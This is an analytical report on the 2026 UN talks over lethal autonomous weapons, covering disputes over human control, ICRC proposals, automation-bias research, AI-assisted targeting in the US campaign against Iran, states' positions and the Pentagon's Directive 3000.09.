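Ireland therefore proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defences, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Norway answered that the wording would not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

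Norway's reading seems workable for air defences. A ship's crew makes its main judgement when it switches the gun to automatic, and can switch the gun off if an airliner approaches. A drone that has lost contact is a harder case because its commander can't send it new orders. The commander could comply only by choosing a mission so short, or an area so empty, that circumstances were unlikely to change.

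The ICRC took a similar view. It told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander can therefore compensate for a weak communications link with tighter limits on time and place.

The report the group adopted on 4 September apparently kept the Chair's word order. The Chair presented it a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, and described a requirement of control and human judgement, with an explanation of how people exercise them and a set of relevant measures. Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that it did not read these words as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control.

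In the final changes, American and Russian diplomats also removed a provision that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article. The December draft did not explicitly require this. Its closest clause was a duty to ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. Read literally, a duty to review every target a machine identifies would forbid autonomous attacks altogether, since the definition covers weapons that find their targets after launch.

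### Time, place, targets and number

Practical limits on use have had wider support than any wording about human control. In its 2023 report, the expert group said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of engagements and a defined perimeter.

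These limits work by keeping the commander's information valid. Suppose scouts report at noon that a valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians. If the nearest village is 20 kilometres away and lorries travel from there at 40 kilometres an hour, civilian traffic could arrive in half an hour. A drone that searches for 20 minutes would be relying on information that is probably still correct, but one that searches for three hours would not, even with equally good software.

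The limit on area has a similar purpose. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, which a few scouts or a surveillance drone may be able to check. If the radius is ten kilometres, the area is 25 times as large, and the commander will probably know much less about who is in it.

A limit on target types excludes objects that the software might recognise but the commander has not considered. For instance, a mission against tanks could exclude lorries because lorries delivering food use the same road. This limit depends on the classifier more than the other limits do, because the drone may still mistake a tractor for a tank.

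A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage when all other safeguards fail. Suppose an army releases 50 drones to attack tanks in a valley, but the tanks have left and the software mistakes tractors for them. If the drones may make only five attacks before a person must reauthorise the mission, they can destroy at most five tractors without further human review. The drones would need a communications link to keep a shared count of attacks, although the commander could set the same limit without one by launching only five single-use drones.

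The Chair's proposal in the final week dropped the reference to the number of engagements, on the grounds that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway called it a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. That seems right, because a commander could limit "scale" without choosing a number.

People who can deactivate the weapon can act on new information. If a bus enters the valley, a crew with a working link can call off the search. A shorter mission provides some of the same protection when the link is unreliable.

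None of these measures includes a numerical limit, such as a maximum area or time. The ICRC pointed this out and argued that, because the measures are so general, all of them should be compulsory. Israel wanted to present them as practical tools for use "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan replied that states could not pick and choose among them. Even if every measure were compulsory, a commander could comply by setting a limit of 500 square kilometres and two days, as long as the attack's effects were lawful.

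### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC asked for two firmer limits in August 2026. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

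The ICRC's main argument for the ban on targeting people is that soldiers can lose or gain legal protection while looking much the same. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian may be carrying a tool that resembles a rifle. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary, and a weapon that matches body shapes cannot determine when that is.

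The argument for the second limit is that a tank remains a military object wherever it is, while other objects are lawful targets only because of their use, intended purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A commander's judgment that the bus is a lawful target may be correct at launch but outdated by the time the weapon reaches it.

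The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction. The December 2025 version was looser because it referred to "military objects" without the words "by nature", which could arguably include a bus full of soldiers.

Some governments reject new restrictions. Israel considers existing humanitarian law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional bans, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

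Another objection is that a ban on targeting people would remove an ability that armies may value highly when using small drones against infantry. The ban could also cover older technology such as mines. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, and its wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. States that still keep such mines may suspect that the new ban would prohibit them too.

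Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would give an enemy a reason to move ammunition in civilian vans, because the weapons could not attack them. That could put more civilians at risk if soldiers became suspicious of every van. But an army following the rule could still attack the vans with piloted drones or other weapons, though it would lose speed and some resistance to jamming.

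The two limits would also leave the problem of surrender unsolved. A tank crew can surrender, and a drone that recognises only the tank may fail to detect this as easily as one that recognises only a human shape. The ICRC claims that objects military by nature present a "significantly lower risk", which is reasonable because far fewer civilians are in tanks than in vans or on foot.

### Experiments on human approval

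Many proposals for human control assume that a person who reviews a machine's choices will catch its mistakes. Automation bias makes this less likely. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts the system, and argues that the bias is a greater danger than the technology itself.

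Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. The experiment varied whether advice came from a person or an AI system and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

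Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected people's choices.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting. However, the experiment did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The respondents were also members of the public, and their answers put no one's life at risk. Horowitz and Kahn chose a scenario in which they saw no reason to expect real decision-makers' attitudes to differ much, but a tired officer with hundreds of files to review is in a different position from someone answering a survey.

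A newer study of West Point cadets is more encouraging. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel. He added that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", so most armies would have to improve their training before expecting similar results.

Real accidents support the survey's findings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined cases involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They found that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. In 2003, for example, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, although people were supervising the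 batteries in both cases. The paper recommends changes to training, design and procedures.

In its December draft, the expert group asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide understandable interfaces and training. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key part of meaningful human control. Confirming that an army had held a training course would be easier than confirming that its officers had learned when to disagree with the software.

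### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how little time reviewers may have. The campaign mostly used software that recommends targets, which falls outside the Geneva definition, but it relied on the same kind of human approval.

Later accounts have blurred the original reporting on the US military's use of AI in Iran. The Washington Post reported in early March that the military had used advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign there. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted the opening of that article. The software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that the system had suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and priorities. By September,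 IANS was summarising the Post's reporting as saying that the chatbot had helped identify nearly 1,000 targets.

The number of strikes is fairly well established. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also gives 1,000 in the first 24 hours. It is much less clear how many of those targets the AI found. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not recommend targets.

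Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets, so any estimate of the time they spent has to assume a number of reviewers.

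If each review team considers one target at a time and works round the clock in shifts, the minutes available per target are 1,440 (the minutes in a day) times the number of teams, divided by the number of targets per day. The table applies this formula to the first day and to the whole opening phase. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days of that phase, or about 342 a day.

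| Hypothetical review teams | First day: 1,000 targets | First 38 days: 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

If the ten teams reviewed every target three times, for instance to check the intelligence, the law and the choice of weapon, each check on the first day would last under five minutes. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 targets during a 12-hour shift, he or she would have 43 seconds for each target.

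The first-day figures are probably too pessimistic. In the American targeting process that Defense One describes, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of buildings not to strike, and lawyers advise the commander before operations staff issue orders. Analysts could have reviewed many of the first day's targets months earlier. But an early review can become outdated if a building's use changes.

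This appears to have happened in Minab, where an American missile hit a girls' school on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence maps did not show the change. Defense One blames a targeting process that moved faster than people could validate it. Klare reports that AI's role is unclear and that officials considered human error more likely than a fault in the new technology.

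More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. A reviewer could have studied the old map all day and still approved the strike, but might have noticed a playground after five minutes with recent satellite images. A minimum review time would not address this problem. Requiring reviewers to consult a recent, independent source would be more useful, because it would keep them from simply repeating the check that produced the recommendation.

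### Limits that leave traces

Outsiders are more likely to find evidence about the limits on an attack than about the thinking behind it.

| Rule | Evidence outsiders might find | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Positions of craters and wreckage | Whether a pilot was steering |
| Maximum duration | Launch and impact times from radar or video | Whether someone renewed the mission |
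| Permitted target types | The object hit, or target profiles in recovered memory | Whether the weapon hit what it aimed at |
| Number of engagements | A count of impacts | Whether someone authorised more attacks |
| Ability to deactivate | A demonstration of the stop command | Whether it works under jamming |
| Human judgement, care or good faith | Approval records, which the attacker holds | What the commander understood |

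A crater can prove that a weapon breached an area limit only if investigators know the limit. Under the expert group's drafts, each commander would choose the area and duration, and the state would not have to disclose them. The limits would be in secret orders, so the state could deny that a drone had crossed them. To make these rules checkable, states would have to set numerical limits in a treaty or deposit each mission's limits with a trusted third party before launch. Armies would resist revealing where they planned to attack, although sealing the record until investigators needed it after an incident would reduce the risk of a leak.

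The Red Cross proposals have an advantage here because they would be the same for every mission. If an autonomous drone destroyed a civilian bus, investigators would not need to establish whether the commander believed soldiers were aboard. A bus is not a military objective by nature, so aiming at it would break the rule. The state could still say that the drone had mistaken the bus for a military vehicle, or that a pilot had been flying the drone.

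The ban on targeting people would be harder to enforce if investigators had only evidence from the strike, because piloted drones also kill soldiers on foot and leave much the same wreckage. Investigators would have a better case if they recovered software with a target profile for human bodies, though a state could say the software uses the profile to avoid people.

The argument in Geneva over "care" and "capacity" involves the same difference. Pakistan described care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act. An examiner could test capacity by sending a stop command to a flying drone and timing its response, but no such test would show whether a commander had taken good-faith care.

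## How states divided in Geneva

The governments that argued over "care" and "capacity" in September 2026 had never agreed on whether to write new law. Pakistan called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, a year before the first expert meeting. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to keep people in control of a weapon's critical functions. Russia and the United States resisted. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban, reports in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that the two countries objected at one of the earlier sessions to calling human control a critical issue for the talks.

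Because any party can block a decision, much of the bargaining was about the mandate, which tells the expert group what to produce. In 2021 the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots said this fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. The 2023 mandate asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which the Chair called "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing published as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This wording let supporters of a treaty draft treaty-like clauses, while opponents could say they had agreed only to a list of elements.

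### Governments that opposed binding rules

According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a new protocol, and discussions to negotiations. It argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it rejects a legal duty of human control. Its line was softer in 2024, when it joined Australia, Canada, Japan and other allies in submitting draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles mostly applied existing law to autonomous weapons and would have created few new duties, but they did include prohibitions.

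Russia also considers existing law sufficient. According to Jurist, Russia cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Unlike the United States, Russia accepts the term "human control", but it wants each state to choose its own methods. Other governments could not check compliance with such a rule, because any method a state chose would satisfy it. Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that discussing the subject outside the CCW, where it has a veto, would be "counterproductive".

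Israel wants no new restrictions and would make practical measures optional. India has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the talks.

Turkey put the most detailed reservations on record. It told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey interprets "must" in the text as referring only to what states' existing obligations require. For example, the text says that states must review the legality of new weapons, but that duty comes from Additional Protocol I, which Turkey has not joined. Under Turkey's interpretation, the paragraph may therefore create no new obligation for it.

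The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies to every weapon, as the opponents say. But the law sets no specific limit on how long a drone may search a valley for tanks, or how many it may attack before someone checks again. Two careful military lawyers could choose different limits, and an outsider would have no agreed standard for judging either choice.

### China's five traits

In a working paper of July 2022, China separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

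- it carries a lethal payload
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits. A ban on such weapons would cover almost nothing that an army would want, and humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The ban would not cover the Harpy, which attacks only radars that match its library, or any drone with a working stop command.

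The first trait concerns the physical weapon, the second and third concern human control, and the last concerns software. An inspector would need evidence of every trait, so the owner could defeat the case by disproving any one of them.

China's description of acceptable weapons was stricter, requiring that people be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that keeps searching for tanks after jamming has cut the link to its operator would not meet that requirement, even though it would not be indiscriminate. China's paper therefore left unclear how to treat many of the weapons that armies now most want.

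China still favoured narrow wording in 2026, when it tried to limit the definition to systems designed primarily to kill people and to delete several software requirements. But at the September preparatory meeting it supported "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies and a mandate acceptable to all. A narrow ban would require China to give up little, and might let it appear more cooperative than the United States or Russia.

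### Governments that wanted a treaty

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the August draft for this structure and for its emphasis on the role of people.

Pakistan submitted its own elements of a legal instrument in 2024. It has long argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier for well-armed states to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. In the final session it defended both the software requirements and people's ability to restrain a weapon after launch.

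Austria's main concern is that governments will each interpret the law in their own way. It told the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law and that the technology was advancing too fast for further delay. It also said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes.

Brazil tried to build a majority around the Chair's rolling text. In September 2025 it delivered a joint statement for 42 countries, and that November 44 countries backed a working paper that called the text "a sufficient basis" for completing the group's mandate (United Nations, 2025). By September 2026 the joint statement had 47 supporters. It called for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying whether this should be binding, which probably made the statement easier to support.

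The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, which take part as observers and cannot vote, both want binding rules. Two days into the Review Conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol within a year. According to Løvold, it had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

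| Participant | View of a binding treaty | Rules it favours or would accept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes | Voluntary guidance on human judgement |
| Russia | Opposes | No new rules; each state chooses its form of human control |
| Israel | Opposes | No new rules; optional practical measures |
| India | Considers it premature | No new binding rules for now |
| Turkey | Opposes | A common framework without new duties |
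| China | Open to a narrow one | A ban on weapons with the five traits |
| Pakistan | Supports | Human control and software requirements |
| Austria | Supports | Human control, with some weapons banned |
| Brazil's group | Wants to negotiate an instrument | The Chair's text, which covered human control and software |
| ICRC | Supports | Human control, software requirements and a ban on targeting people |
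| Stop Killer Robots | Supports | Human control, software requirements and a ban on targeting people |

Limits on the size, range or number of weapons would be the easiest for inspectors to check, but none of these participants made them a central demand.

### Counting the supporters

By 4 September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots, had counted 46 by the end of 2025, then added 26 in March and four in the final session. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members.

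These states had endorsed versions of the text from May 2025 to the start of the final session, before the deletions. The count therefore does not show how many were satisfied with the text the group adopted.

Other totals are higher because they use broader criteria. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, including states outside the CCW. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a total of 98. Jurist describes these as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

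Opposition was stronger among the governments that spoke most. In March, 26 states each made at least five statements. Thirteen of them supported a binding instrument, eight opposed it and five had not declared a position. Because the body works by consensus, any single state can block a text, and eight active opponents can greatly influence what it says.

### The last day of the September session

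The expert group's final session was due to end on Friday 4 September. That evening the Chair suspended the public meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegates to return at 7.30 to finish the report. They adopted it in the early hours of Saturday, though it officially counts as Friday's work.

Most of what outsiders know about the late changes comes from a Washington Post article based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. American and Russian diplomats pressed for extensive deletions in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

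The deletions included requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, a reference to ethical considerations, and human review of targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text covers only humanitarian law, while the earlier draft referred to international law in general. The change removes the explicit link to human rights law, which limits how police may use force and also applies in wartime.

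Like the United States and Russia, China, India and the United Arab Emirates wanted some of these changes and had objected to some of the software terms. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which fits the public debates better than saying that two countries overruled everyone else.

The adopted report kept a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and measures on accountability. It also kept part of the idea behind predictability. According to the Chair, the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

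The Chair, comparing the agreed elements with the group's earlier achievements, called them "a monumental result" and said the CCW could now continue from a stronger position than ever before. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group had agreed on a substantive text that Russia, the United States, Austria and Pakistan could all accept.

Austria and Human Rights Watch compared the report with the draft under discussion at the start of the week. Austria said the result was "quite below our expectations", but also called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat". Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". During the session it had warned that anything weaker than the existing draft would undo years of progress, but afterwards it said the shorter text was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

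Both assessments are fair. Agreement on the definition and on human judgement gave later negotiators a starting point. But the deletions removed some of the clauses that engineers could have turned into tests, and much of the remaining text restates existing legal duties.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how to continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

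The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Once the talks resumed, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed.

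| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "a protocol", later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
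| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates seem to have been unsure what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up a guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

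This account comes from a newsletter that favours a treaty, and much of the bargaining happened behind closed doors. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, also attributes the failure to Russian objections and says the talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Løvold's headline blames the United States as well, which had argued for voluntary norms throughout, but the reports name only Russia as refusing the final wording.

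Delegates approved a draft final document under which the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) likewise reports that the conference left the instrument's legal force to the group's recommendation. The parties would have to accept that recommendation by consensus.

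The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Switzerland had presided over the conference and had reason to defend the result, but the group's mandates did advance somewhat, from producing "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an actual instrument in 2026.

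A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted five years later. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more, because a text that only encourages good practice would now fulfil the mandate, and supporters of a treaty can no longer point to an agreed commitment to anything stronger.

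The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Votes in New York

The consensus rule does not apply in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

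The committee had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. Opponents were still few in 2026, but they now included the United States and Israel, and India no longer voted against.

The vote shows that very few governments openly oppose negotiations, but the 163 states that supported the resolution did not promise to join a treaty. The resolution calls for "an instrument", which might be voluntary, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

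Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in separate conferences, and the General Assembly convened the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A majority could do the same for autonomous weapons and write stronger rules than Russia or the United States would accept.

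Support would probably shrink if the talks left the CCW. The United Kingdom told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the work, and some other governments that voted for negotiations may want them only in a forum that includes the major military powers. A treaty without those powers could still stigmatise the weapons and influence manufacturers and allies, but any inspectors it had would have no right to visit American, Russian or Israeli bases. Stigma can also weaken when states feel threatened, as it did when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.

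### Verification in the talks

The agreed elements that the Chair listed in September did not include a separate one on verification between states. The measures on risk reduction and accountability could produce useful records, but each state would normally keep its own.

Turkey came close to raising inspections with its reservation about sharing source code and training data. Other delegations may well have raised them during 30 days of formal meetings and many private consultations, but the main public arguments were about whether the rules should be binding, what they should contain and which forum should write them.

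Each side had reasons to leave verification for later. Governments that opposed new duties had no need for a way to check compliance. Supporters of a treaty were struggling to keep the word "negotiate", and a proposal for inspectors would have given their opponents another objection. Humanitarian treaties often rely on each state to police its own forces, so diplomats who saw the instrument as a humanitarian treaty may not have thought inspections necessary.

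The expert group's new mandate lasts two years, during which a delegation could propose inspections, shared test results or sealed mission records. Any party, including Turkey, could block the proposal.

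## National directives and weapon reviews

Governments cannot agree on binding rules in Geneva, but they still write rules for their own armed forces. The best known are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sets out how officials must review an autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they use it.

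American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although some news reports have described the directive as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Under the directive, a quadcopter and a robotic warship go through the same review.

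The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had only administrative changes in its first decade. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 version the first major update. The update added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group of officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update an inadequate response to the risks.

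### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva group does, but refers only to selecting and engaging targets, not identifying them. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if its owner intends it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. The Geneva Chair made nearly the same distinction in September 2026, but only in a spoken explanation.

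The classification can depend on tactics. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when their seekers switch on. The directive treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target. A crew that fired the same missile into a crowded strait and left it to find a ship would be using it as an autonomous weapon. An inspector could not tell from the missile which tactics its crew would use.

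Whether a weapon needs senior approval can also depend on the military's intentions. A quadcopter that a pilot steers into its target doesn't need approval. If the army adds a mode in which the drone finds its own targets, the drone counts as a modified version of a non-autonomous weapon and needs approval, even if crews will usually fly it by hand. But if the army intends the update only to follow a lorry that the pilot has marked, the drone apparently remains semi-autonomous, even if the same software could find lorries by itself. The Geneva definition depends on capability, so it would probably include this drone.

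The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms or cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. An unarmed scout drone is outside the directive even if its camera guides another unit's missile.

### Weapons exempt from senior review

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
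- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only supervised weapons that attack equipment. A weapon is "supervised" if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship clearly qualifies, but a sentry gun that selected people as targets would need senior approval.

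The exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels is looser because it does not mention sudden or massed attacks. It might cover a gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at any hostile vessel nearby while an operator watches from shore. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they do not need an under secretary's approval.

### Two rounds of approval

All other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three before fielding.

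| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow this |
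| Errors | The design limits failures and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first stage, the officials must also confirm that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or request more input from an operator. This requirement resembles the limits on use in the Geneva drafts, and like them it sets no maximum time or area.

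The definitions of the two stages allow a company to build and fly a prototype before any of these officials has considered it. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

### Testing without a pass mark

The directive requires tests of both hardware and software against an adversary who adapts, for example by using decoys. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the main operational tests, they must run new tests to confirm that further software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and should use automated tools where feasible. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, testers may have to examine that state separately or test the whole weapon again.

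The directive contains no error rates. Officials must set minimum standards of reliability elsewhere. "Minimizing" failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A reader cannot tell whether a classifier could pass if it wrongly flagged one lorry in 100, or only if it wrongly flagged one in 20,000.

Some terms in the US directive are stronger than those kept in the expert group's report in Geneva. The directive calls for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and its ethical principles include traceability and reliability. American diplomats nevertheless helped remove similar wording from the group's report. The United States evidently considers these reasonable goals for its own engineers but did not want them in an international text that others could cite against it.

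The officials must also confirm before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as attacks on tractors. This requirement is sensible, but it also means that an approved American weapon will be easy to change after any outside inspection.

Good testing also needs staff and money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

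### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, so a new weapon could enter service without the two rounds of approval. The waiver covers only that review, so the requirements for testing and a legal review would remain.

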